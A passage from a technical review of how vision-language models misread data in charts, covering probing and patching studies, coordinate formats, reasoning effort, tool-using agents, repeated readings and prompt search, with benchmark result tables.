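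- *Failed access.* The encoder records the position, but the language model can't get at it or can't turn it into a number.
- *Faulty reasoning.* The position reaches the language model intact, and the mistake comes afterwards. The model may slip in its arithmetic or, as with the altered diamonds data, prefer the answer it expected.

These explanations predict different results in three tests.

| Explanation | Can the position be recovered from the encoder's output? | What happens if the model receives the true coordinates as text? | Does more reasoning help? |
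|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder loss | No | The answer improves | Little |
| Failed access | Yes | The answer improves | Little |
| Faulty reasoning | Yes | The answer stays wrong | Often |

Only the test of the encoder's output separates encoder loss from failed access, and it requires looking inside the model.

### Simple scatter plots in FUGU

Tartaglini and colleagues built FUGU, short for Fundamentals of Graph Understanding, to find out which explanation holds. It has 768 computer-generated scatter plots with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points. Both axes run from 0 to 8, and every point has whole-number coordinates. Each point has its own combination of shape and colour, so a question can refer to "the red star". The 3,968 questions cover the number of points, the position of a given point, the distance between two points, the highest, lowest, leftmost or rightmost point, and the points' average position.

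Three open models answered the questions. LLaMA-3.2 (11 billion parameters) got 55% right, LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion) 56% and InternVL3 (14 billion) 69%. Accuracy fell as the plots contained more points. All three models always counted correctly when there was one point and never when there were sixteen.

LLaMA and InternVL3 often wrote out the points' coordinates and then calculated from them, so Tartaglini and colleagues tested that step separately. LLaMA listed 91% of coordinates correctly on the simplest plots and 20% on the most crowded ones. LLaVA peaked at 60% and also fell to 20%, while InternVL3 stayed close to 100%.

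One faulty list in the paper puts the red star at (7, 7) and the blue triangle at (1, 3), which are the positions of the red circle and the blue square. The model found real points but matched them to the wrong names, much like a legend error.

The researchers then started each model's answer with the true coordinates and let the model continue. This substantially raised accuracy on the basic tasks for LLaMA and LLaVA, so faulty reasoning can't be the main cause of their errors, though it does cause some. LLaMA's answers about distances didn't improve, and most of its wrong distances were off by only about one unit. Tartaglini and colleagues suspect that the squares and square roots in the distance formula cause these errors.

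### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that someone trains on the internal vectors of a model while leaving the model itself unchanged. If h is the list of numbers at one layer, the probe calculates

s = Wh + b

which gives a score for each possible answer, and it picks the highest. Training adjusts only W and b. Since the probe can do no more than weight the numbers and add them up, its success means that the information is present in an easily readable form.

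Tartaglini and colleagues trained a probe at each layer for each of the 16 shapes and colours. Each probe had to choose among eight x-values and eight y-values. They trained the probes on 1,200 images and tested them on 400 others, in which the points lay at combinations of x and y that did not appear in the training images.

The probes recovered the coordinates from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy, even when the model itself answered wrongly. In the language models, probe accuracy dropped sharply for LLaVA, rose slowly for LLaMA without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high for InternVL3. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the handoff from the vision encoder to the language model, where the language model fails to access information the encoder has captured.

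But the probes only had to find whole numbers. LLaMA's encoder divides a 560-by-560-pixel image into 14-by-14-pixel patches. If a plot filled the image, one unit on the axis would span 70 pixels, or five patches. FUGU therefore rules out a large loss of position in the encoder, but not the loss of the one or two pixels that often separate a good reading from a 5% error.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested finer detail in *Grid2Matrix*. They gave models a 512-by-512-pixel image divided into cells, each in one of three colours, and asked for the number that stood for each cell's colour. They also trained a small network to read the colours from the encoders of two open models, both of which use 16-by-16-pixel patches.

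| Grid | Width of a cell | Cells recovered, InternVL3.5 8B | Cells recovered, Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 16 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | 10.7 pixels | 99% | 72% |
| 64 × 64 | 8 pixels | 69% | 55% |

Guessing would give about 33%, so the encoders do lose detail once it is much smaller than a patch. The full models fail at much larger sizes. Neither model could write out a 9 × 9 grid without a mistake, and Qwen3-VL got only 35% of the cells right on a 12 × 12 grid, although its cells were each more than 40 pixels wide.

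The gap probably exaggerates how badly a model would read a single point. The small network had been trained on the task, while the models had not. The models also had to write dozens of numbers in order, and their accuracy generally fell towards the right and the bottom of the grid, possibly because they lost track of their position in it.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can succeed by picking up features that the model ignores, as Tartaglini and colleagues point out. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information:

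1. Run the model on one chart and save the vectors from a particular layer and area of the image.
2. Run it with the same question on a second chart that differs in one respect.
3. During the second run, replace the vectors in that area with the saved ones and let the model finish.

If the answer changes to the one that fits the first chart, the replaced vectors carried information that the model uses.

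In FUGU, replacing the patches that contained data points at the encoder's first layer always changed the answer, because this amounts to replacing that part of the image. In deeper layers, replacing these patches had less effect, and replacing the whole layer changed the answer more often than replacing the points or their surroundings alone. The encoder thus spreads information about the points across the image. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that a language model extracts this information more easily when it stays concentrated near the points, as in InternVL3, but a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't establish this.

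Niu and colleagues used patching to follow the reading of a bar in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Let M be the log-probability of the original chart's answer minus that of the altered chart's answer. The effect of a patch is

R = (M_p − M_c) / (M_o − M_c)

where M_o comes from the original chart, M_c from the altered one and M_p from the altered one after patching. An R of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for the original answer, and 0 means that it did nothing. When the charts differed in the height of one bar, patching the area around its top gave 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49. The models rely mostly on the part of the bar that a person would look at.

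Another experiment shows that the models also combine height with scale. Suppose a bar reads 20. In a second chart, the bar is one tick taller and reads 25. In a third, it has its original height, but the axis numbers are doubled, so it reads 40. Niu and colleagues inserted the taller bar's vectors and the doubled axis's vectors into a run on the first chart. A model that combines height and scale should answer 50, which none of the three charts shows. Of the four possible answers, the combined answer was the most probable in 91% of cases for Qwen and 99.6% for InternVL. Both models have learned something equivalent to axis calibration for these simple charts.

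Niu and colleagues patched only charts that both models had read correctly, so their results don't show where misreadings arise. Two studies of photographs examine wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested three open models on questions about which objects a photograph contains. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the middle layers encoded the right answer, yet patching an entire layer never meaningfully changed the output. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that LLaVA-1.6-7B had encoded the evidence it needed in 84% of its errors about features such as colour and material, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 70%. Small open models evidently often fail to use information they have encoded, but neither study used charts.

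A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that probes on averaged image features missed exact object counts that were recoverable from the separate patches. FUGU's language-model probes read the vectors of the words in the prompt, so a low score might mean that the position was still in the image vectors and hadn't reached those words.

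*Sophon* (2026) places the failure later than FUGU does. In four open models, including LLaVA-OneVision, probes could still recover left versus right from the language model's layers, and the information was lost only when the model produced its answer. Left and right are much coarser than coordinates, so both results can be true.

### What the handoff doesn't explain

The handoff account fits LLaMA and LLaVA better than InternVL3. InternVL3 gave the right position for 92% of points but the right average position for only 22% of plots. It listed the coordinates of sixteen points almost perfectly but never counted them correctly. Most of its errors must arise after it has extracted the positions.

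Supplying the true coordinates made all three models worse when the question concerned the overall pattern. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this on further plots with 16 to 128 points, asking whether the correlation was above 0.5, which of two clusters a point belonged to, which type of curve fitted the data and where the outlier was. Clusters are hard to see in a list of 128 number pairs, and the models seem to get more from the image itself. The handoff may therefore pass on general shape better than exact position.

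Training helped but didn't remove the errors. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples covering both the basic and the pattern tasks.

| Model | All tasks, before | All tasks, after | Position of a point, before | Position of a point, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 54.2% | 77.7% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 59.4% | 77.9% | 41.9% | 88.0% |
| InternVL3 14B | 67.1% | 85.9% | 91.5% | 99.2% |

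Tartaglini and colleagues see the remaining errors as a sign of fundamental limits in how these models are built. That is less convincing given that LLaVA's accuracy on position more than doubled without any change to its design. Much of InternVL3's remaining error was in the pattern tasks, such as correlation, where it scored 71%. Some of that error may be unavoidable, since a plot with a correlation just below 0.5 looks the same as one just above it.

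### The same position in words and in numbers

Some apparent vision failures may come from how a model has to express a position. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on 200 photographs. He divided each into nine cells and asked which cell contained a named object. The model always answered with a number from 1 to 9, and only the description of the nine options changed. In a 640 by 426 pixel photograph, the same cell could appear as "middle-right", as the pixel coordinates (533, 213), or as (833, 500) on a scale from 0 to 999 in both directions.

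| Model | Words | 0–999 scale | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, September 2026 | 94.5% | 94.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 22.0% | 34.0% |

Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B clearly had information about where many of the objects were, but it could rarely pick out the matching pixel coordinates. It had little trouble with the reverse task, naming the object at given pixel coordinates. It was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 96% when the question gave the position in words.

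The coordinate system can affect which model scores higher. The two Qwen models are level when the options are in words, but the older one leads by 39 points with pixels and the newer one leads by 54 with the 0–999 scale. Each does better with the system its developers say they trained it on.

Qwen2.5-VL scores 5%, which is below chance, because it often mistakes coordinates on the 0–999 scale for pixels. If the coordinates in the example were pixels, (833, 500) would lie outside the photograph, and the option closest to the object would be (500, 167), which actually means the top centre. In 53% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL chose the option this mistake would lead to.

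Frontera Del Valle also printed a cell name beside each pair of coordinates. Correct names raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy with pixel coordinates from 20% to 39%. He then attached wrong names to test whether the model was reading the coordinates. With pixel coordinates, it followed the coordinates in 16% of cases and the name in 25%. On the 0–999 scale, it followed the coordinates in 45% and the name in 14%. Contrary to his prediction, this measure did not show how accurate the model would be with two other coordinate systems.

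These results suggest that some of the apparent handoff failure in FUGU could happen later, when the model has to express a position as a number, which would agree with *Sophon*. That can't be the whole explanation, because FUGU's questions about the highest or lowest point need only a colour and a shape as the answer. LLaVA got 66% of these right, even though it wrote coordinates in only 17% of its responses.

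The photographs also require much less precision than a graph does. A model can locate a mark in the middle-right cell without being able to tell 4 from 4.99. A benchmark about photographs can use words instead of coordinates, but the value of a plotted point has to be a number.

### How much applies to newer models

The strongest models had already solved FUGU's position task in 2025. Tartaglini and colleagues report in an appendix that GPT-5 located every point correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash located 99.6% of them. Neither had the trouble with whole-number coordinates that LLaMA and LLaVA had.

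GPT-5 nevertheless got only 20% of the average positions right, which is odd because it answered 99.8% of the distance questions correctly. The 1,000-token limit on responses may have cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer, but the paper doesn't report whether it did. Frontera Del Valle ran into this problem when one model returned ten empty responses in a row because it had used its whole token allowance on reasoning.

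Leading models still make errors on finer readings. GPT-5.6 Sol misses one value in eight by more than 5% on PlotGround, and FUGU can't show why because it uses whole numbers. In the Grid2Matrix tests, Gemini 3 Flash copied 97% of the 9 × 9 grids perfectly, 70% of the 12 × 12 grids and none of the 20 × 20 grids. This looks like the collapse in the open models, where much of the lost information was still in the encoder. A failure to use information in the encoder is a plausible explanation for the errors of the leading models in 2026, but researchers outside the companies can't probe or patch closed models, and nobody has measured this failure in them directly.

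### Whether more reasoning helps

Researchers who can't inspect a closed model can still vary how long it reasons. If faulty reasoning caused most misreadings, longer reasoning should remove many of them. The table shows the Chartography scores of the twelve models that Garre and colleagues ran at two reasoning settings.

| Model | Change in points | Default | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.5 | 14.1% | 29.6% |
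| GPT-5.6 Luna | +10.0 | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +7.4 | 26.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.5 | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +5.3 | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +4.6 | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +4.4 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +2.9 | 13.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.5 | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | +1.2 | 11.7% | 12.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +0.8 | 23.6% | 24.4% |
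| Grok 4.5 | −0.6 | 17.3% | 16.7% |

Raising the reasoning setting improved scores by a median of 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 more than doubled its score, so reasoning matters for some models, at least on questions that also involve calculation. Yet every model still failed more than half the time at the higher setting. The settings also differ between companies, so a small gain may only reflect a small increase in reasoning.

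The gains are limited partly because models often continue reasoning from a misread value instead of rechecking the chart. Garre and colleagues found that some models generated more than 20,000 tokens per question and still scored below cheaper models. Many reasoning errors in LegendBench also seemed to begin with a misread legend or value.

Newer models show a similar pattern on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, 316 of them with images. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31%, and miscounting objects, at 23%.

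An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these causes, and people only spot-checked them. A second model classified 72% of the errors as visual. The share also depends on the questions used, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. A "visual" error here means that the answer doesn't match the image. Either encoder loss or failed access could cause this.

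Kelly and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning settings. They grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and gave credit for a set only if a model answered all four correctly on each of four attempts. The table shows the average gain across the 18 models.

| Type of question | Gain from more reasoning, in points |
|---|---|
| Following constraints, such as a required format | 28.5 |
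| Arithmetic | 19.6 |
| Reading text and symbols in images | 5.7 |
| Graphs and charts | 5.0 |
| Arrows and pointers | 2.0 |
| Counting objects | 1.9 |

More reasoning helped far less with graphs than with arithmetic, as encoder loss and failed access both predict. The estimate for graphs is rough because it is based on only 28 questions. For one model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the score on visual questions fell from 62% at the low reasoning setting to 48% at the highest, while average reasoning per question across the whole test rose from about 600 tokens to almost 14,000. Part of that drop in score could be chance, since there were only 51 sets of visual questions.

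## Reducing misreadings with tools, source data and repeated checks

More reasoning does little to help models read graphs, partly because they misjudge a mark's position and then keep reasoning from it. A model that can run code can instead treat the figure as a grid of coloured pixels, find the mark's row and calculate the value from it.

### Measuring pixels

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps with software tools. On the invented plot, an agent could read the start of series A like this:

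1. *Crop and enlarge.* It cuts out the plot and enlarges it. This adds no detail, but each image patch now covers less of the plot. At four times the size, a 28-pixel patch spans 1.4 units instead of 5.6.
2. *Find the ticks.* It scans the pixels beside the vertical axis for short dark lines and finds them at rows 100, 200 and 300.
3. *Fit the calibration.* It reads the labels 20, 0 and −20 and fits a straight line through the three pairs, which gives v = 40 − 0.2p.
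4. *Locate the mark by colour.* It takes the colour of series A from the legend, selects the pixels of that colour in the column where the series starts, and averages their rows. If the line covers rows 239 to 241, the average is 240.
5. *Convert.* The value is 40 − 0.2 × 240 = −8.

The calculation has no preference for round numbers or labelled ticks, but it works with whatever the model gives it.

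| The model's mistake | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the tick values upside down, as −20, 0 and 20 | 0.2 × 240 − 40 | +8 |
| Picks the colour of series B | 40 − 0.2 × 150 | +10 |
| Measures the end of the series instead of the start | 40 − 0.2 × 180 | +4 |

These results look as precise as the right one. Fitting a line through all the ticks, as Scatteract does, exposes a single missed minus sign because the three ticks no longer lie on a line. But if the agent enters all three values in reverse order, the line still fits perfectly, so it doesn't reveal the error. The agent has to get the direction of the axis from the labels and choose the right panel, legend entry and mark before it measures anything.

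Selecting by colour doesn't work when one line hides another or when a black-and-white figure distinguishes its series by line style. *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature* (2022) notes that image resolution limits the precision of any measurement made this way, and that JPEG compression can blur the edges of data points.

### Reading coordinates from the file

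Vector figures avoid these limits because the file stores the position of each mark. If a reader can select the text in a figure, it is probably a vector figure. *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature* notes that the file even includes data points completely hidden behind others. However, the file also includes the legend's sample symbols and marks from other figures on the page, and someone has to remove these.

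Sun and Xiao wrote a program that extracts the data without human help. Let Δ be the smallest step between coordinates that the file can store, ε the relative error of the calibration, and a and b the constants that turn values into positions. To a close approximation, the recovered value v̂ then satisfies

|v̂ − v| ≤ Δ / (2|a|) + ε(|v| + |b/a|)

The first term comes from rounding in the file and the second from the calibration. Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, writes marker positions in a PDF to ten decimal places, so the first term hardly matters. The second term is usually between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the axis range. On the invented plot, that would be at most 0.04 units, or a fifth of a pixel.

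The file format also affects how precisely the data can be recovered. Matplotlib's PostScript files keep only three decimal places, and converting a PDF to SVG, another vector format, loses a good deal of precision. Still, the program recovered the Keeling curve, a long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, to within about 5 parts in 10,000 of the published data.

To check a result, the program redraws the recovered data and compares the new marks, lines and ticks with the original ones. Sun and Xiao put the probability that unrelated data would match at no more than 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ for 20 points with each coordinate recorded to about one part in a thousand. But the check doesn't cover text, so a match can't rule out a sign error or a wrong series name. If the program missed the minus sign on every label of an axis running from −30 to −10, the redrawn marks would still land in the right places.

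### Figures compared with source tables

An agent doesn't need to measure a figure if it has the numbers behind it. PlotGround links each question to the data file that holds the answer, so Zhang and colleagues could ask for the same value from the figure or the file. They rewrote 500 questions to remove any mention of figures, panels or tables. One question about a labelled point in panel A, for example, became a question about how a drug changes the activity of a particular gene in a particular cell line. They also excluded questions that the paper's text answers directly.

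Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question three times. It always had the paper's text, along with the figures, the source tables or both.

| Provided with the text | Within 5% | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.408 | 139 seconds |
| Source tables | 97.4% | $0.113 | 51 seconds |
| Figures and source tables | 98.2% | $0.115 | 51 seconds |

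With only the figures, the agent took about 26 turns per question. It repeatedly cropped and enlarged the panel, and in most runs it measured pixel positions. Among its answers within 5% of the correct value, the median error was 0.39%, compared with 0.001% for answers from the tables.

Claude Sonnet 5 got 74.4% of PlotGround's questions right in a single response without tools. The difference between this score and the agent's 90.0% doesn't measure the benefit of tools, because the agent answered differently worded questions about a subset of the figures, saw the images at a different resolution and could read the paper. The paper's text may have helped it understand the figures, but the reworded questions no longer specified which panel to look at.

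The 90.0% probably also overstates this agent's accuracy, because the same model helped build PlotGround and discarded questions it had badly misread. The score for tables may be too high as well, because PlotGround leaves out panels whose link to the data file is complicated or unclear.

Giving the agent both tables and figures didn't lead it to check one against the other. It opened the table for 492 of the 500 questions and looked at a figure for only 20. Adding figures to the tables raised the number of correct answers by four, which could be chance.

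### Tools on laboratory images

Lau and colleagues ran the same models on the same 161 VIALS questions with and without tools for cropping, enlarging and measuring the images, a comparison that PlotGround lacks. The table gives average accuracy over three attempts. All the models used the same agent software, OpenCode.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
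| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

Six of the seven models improved, most by a lot. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the extra tokens, but the largest gains are far bigger than any from longer reasoning alone on Chartography.

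Lau and colleagues call the errors that tools correct a perception gap, because the model had the knowledge to answer but couldn't see the image well enough. They call the rest an interpretation gap, since many of these errors come from misunderstanding an image's conventions. Only about one in seven of the questions uses a plot with axes, so the gains from tools may not fully carry over to graphs.

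Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) repeats the test with newer models. Each model attempts every task three times with tools and gets credit for a task only if all three answers are correct. The results date from 6 November 2026.

| Model | All three answers correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% |
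| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% |

The top score is slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's 65.8% in the earlier test, but the earlier score was an average over single attempts, an easier standard. The stricter rule makes a large difference for some models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent.

Using tools more often didn't necessarily help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores differed by one point. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost roughly thirty times as much and scored only two points higher.

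One task was to find the weight range of the protein in spot 22 from an image of a gel, on which proteins spread out by weight, with bands of known weight along the vertical axis. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It located the bands of known weight, interpolated on a logarithmic scale and got 48.7 kDa for the centre of the spot.

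Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, drew grids and reference lines, viewed 20 images and answered 50 to 70 kDa. Its explanation refers to the printed number "22" and the arrow leading from it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the number's position as 53 kDa, 13 pixels above the spot. Artificial Analysis concludes that Grok probably based its answer on the label instead of the faint spot. More measuring couldn't correct that mistake, just as it couldn't correct the choice of series B's colour on the invented plot.

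### Combining several readings

A model often reads the same chart differently when it is run more than once. Berkane and colleagues ran TinyChart, a small model specialised in charts, 20 times on each of their 1,000 World Bank charts. For 99.4% of the charts, at least one of the 20 tables it produced differed from the others.

Self-ensembling uses the variation between repeated readings to correct errors. The model extracts the graph's whole data table up to 20 times. A program then matches rows and columns with similar labels, drops labels that appear in fewer than a fifth of the tables, and takes the median of the readings for each cell. The extraction stops early if the medians stabilize.

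Suppose a model reads the start of series A five times and gets −8.2, −8, −7.8, 0 and +8. The 0 is the value of a tick mark rather than the data point, and the +8 is missing its minus sign. The median is still −7.8, close to the true value, but the mean is −3.2. In a test with Llama 4 Scout, taking medians raised the score from 30.4 to 33.1 out of 100, while taking means raised it only to 30.5.

| Model | Score, one reading | Score, combined readings | Cost, one reading | Cost, combined readings |
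|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 52.9 | 56.2 | $0.63 | $9.03 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.1 | 43.2 | $1.06 | $14.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 33.1 | $0.28 | $4.47 |

Seed 1.6 Flash improved the most, by 23% of its original score. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 when it read each of the 1,000 charts only once, at a total cost of $11.09. This was cheaper and far more accurate than many readings by a weaker model.

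Some of the gain came from more complete tables rather than more accurate readings. For Llama 4 Scout, combining readings recovered many missing data points, but the share of wrong values rose slightly. For Qwen3-VL and Seed 1.6 Flash, missing points and wrong values both became less common.

Combining readings works only if the errors vary. If a model drops a minus sign in 20% of its readings, independently each time, a majority of five readings will have the wrong sign only about 6% of the time. If it drops the sign in 60% of readings, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time, more often than a single reading would be. Berkane and colleagues warn that their method can reinforce a consistent mistake in this way.

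Asking different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. For the bar in PlotGround with a true value of 4.99, eight of the sixteen models answered 4, and the median of all sixteen answers would be 4 or barely above it.

Disagreement between readings of the same chart can be a warning that they are wrong. Berkane and colleagues measure disagreement as the typical distance of the readings from their median, relative to the size of the median. Charts with more disagreement tended to score lower, but the correlations were fairly weak (−0.30 to −0.37).

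This measure can also miss a disagreement about the sign. If the five readings are −8.2, −7.8, +7.8, +8 and +8, the median is +7.8. The typical distance from it is only 0.2, or 2.6%, because three readings agree closely, even though the other two are negative. A program that counted the signs separately would detect the disagreement.

Asking a model how confident it is does little to protect against misreadings. Lau and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Among the seven models that gave enough low ratings to compare, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those rated lower. But no model got more than 30% of its high-confidence answers right.

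### Changing the procedure around the model

Some answers are marked wrong because of their format, even when the model has read the graph correctly. If the reference answer is 38 and a benchmark demands an exact match, "The value is 38%" counts as wrong. In *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution*, Dubey, Rana and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy a model can gain if only the program around it changes. This program contains the prompt, hints for each type of question, a limit on answer length and rules for cleaning up the answer.

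The search started with a deliberately simple program with a plain prompt and no cleaning rules. In each of 25 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash received examples of the program's failures and rewrote part of it. The search kept up to ten good versions to build on and saved the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

Across three small open models and four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 41.3%. The gains varied enormously.

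| Model and benchmark | Starting program | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B on ChartQA | 0.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B on EvoChartQA | 1.0% | 47.4% |
| InternVL3 on ChartQA | 49.5% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3 on PlotQA | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| SmolVLM2 on CharXiv | 35.2% | 37.5% |

Dubey and colleagues attribute the largest gains to formatting. Qwen3-VL-2B had written long explanations that could never match the reference exactly. Where the answers were already short and clean and the remaining errors were mostly perceptual, accuracy rose by only two or three points. Those smaller gains better indicate how much the method can help someone who doesn't care about the format of the answers.

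However, the evolved program sometimes improved the reading itself as well as the formatting. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B first gave the highest tick label as 58 and then, with the evolved program, correctly as 60. Regrading the original answers with a judge that ignores wording would show how much of the gain came from formatting, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

The size of the largest gain is also uncertain. In a more detailed comparison on 128 ChartQA questions, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 38.3% with the starting program, not 0.5%, and 58.6% with the evolved one. The two starting scores differ too much for chance to explain. A hand-tuned program scored 56.3% on the same questions, three correct answers fewer than the evolved program. Asking for a short answer in the right format may therefore be enough to get much of the improvement.

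### Judging an agent's own plots

Agents that analyse data often draw plots, and a misleading plot can reveal a mistake in the analysis. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) describes a research system in which a vision-language model judges each new plot. GPT-4o first lists the features a correct plot should have. The judge then checks the plot against this list without seeing the code. If it finds a problem, another agent looks for the cause in the code.

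In one case, the system plotted how strongly the radiation left over from the early universe varies at different angular scales. According to the list, the first peak should have been near 220 on the horizontal axis, with a height of about 5,600. The judge noticed that the peak was near 900 and far too high. The code had applied a scaling factor twice, and the plot passed the check after the system removed the extra factor. The judge didn't need to read the plot precisely to catch an error this large.

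Gandhi and colleagues also tested the system on ten tasks. Each task gives it a dataset and a standard explanation that doesn't fit the data, such as a steady oscillation when the oscillation dies away. The system has to find a better explanation.

| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Coding agents alone | 2–3 of 10 |
| With a review of the statistics as text | 4–5 of 10 |
| With a judge that sees the plots | 7–8 of 10 |

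The fairest comparison changes only the judge's input. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the system solved five of ten tasks when the judge received text, and the same five plus three more when it received plots. If plots were no better than text, all three differences would still favor plots one time in eight by chance. The result is promising, but ten tasks are too few to establish the size of the benefit.

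This kind of judge is best at catching plots that look wrong. It will pass a plot from a faulty analysis if the curve looks as expected. It may also send back a correct plot for correction because the result is surprising. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave the system a second mode, which it used for the ten tasks. When it finds an unexpected feature in this mode, the system tests other explanations instead of debugging the code. Someone still has to choose the mode, which requires some idea of whether a surprise is more likely to be a discovery or a mistake.

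### Figures that disagree with their data

An accurate reading can also expose a mistake in the paper. While checking PlotGround's questions, Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that didn't match the data their authors had deposited. In one, the data file gives a p-value of 5.27 × 10⁻⁹ for a group of genes. On the figure's scale, that is

−log₁₀(5.27 × 10⁻⁹) = 8.28

but the bar ends at about 7.7. The axis stops at 8, so the software might have cut off the bar, but then it would have reached the edge of the plot. In another figure, one group of animals is the first to reach zero survival, while according to the data file it was a different group.

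GPT-5.6 Sol's reading agreed with the figure in all eight cases. This is good evidence that the model was reading the image, but it doesn't show whether the figure or the data file was wrong. Zhang and colleagues couldn't resolve the differences from the published material. Sun and Xiao recommend that people review any mismatch and not treat it as an accusation.

PlotGround probably missed some of the figures that differed most from their data, because the rule that removed the agent's worst misreadings would have removed such figures too.

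Automatic checks for such mismatches would currently raise many false alarms. PlotGround had 1,205 candidate questions, eight of which involved a real mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol misreads about 12.5% of values by more than 5%, so a check that used one reading per question would wrongly flag about 150 of the other 1,197. At best, about one flag in twenty would mark a real mismatch. Even so, a person with WebPlotDigitizer would need to measure fewer than 160 marks instead of 1,205.
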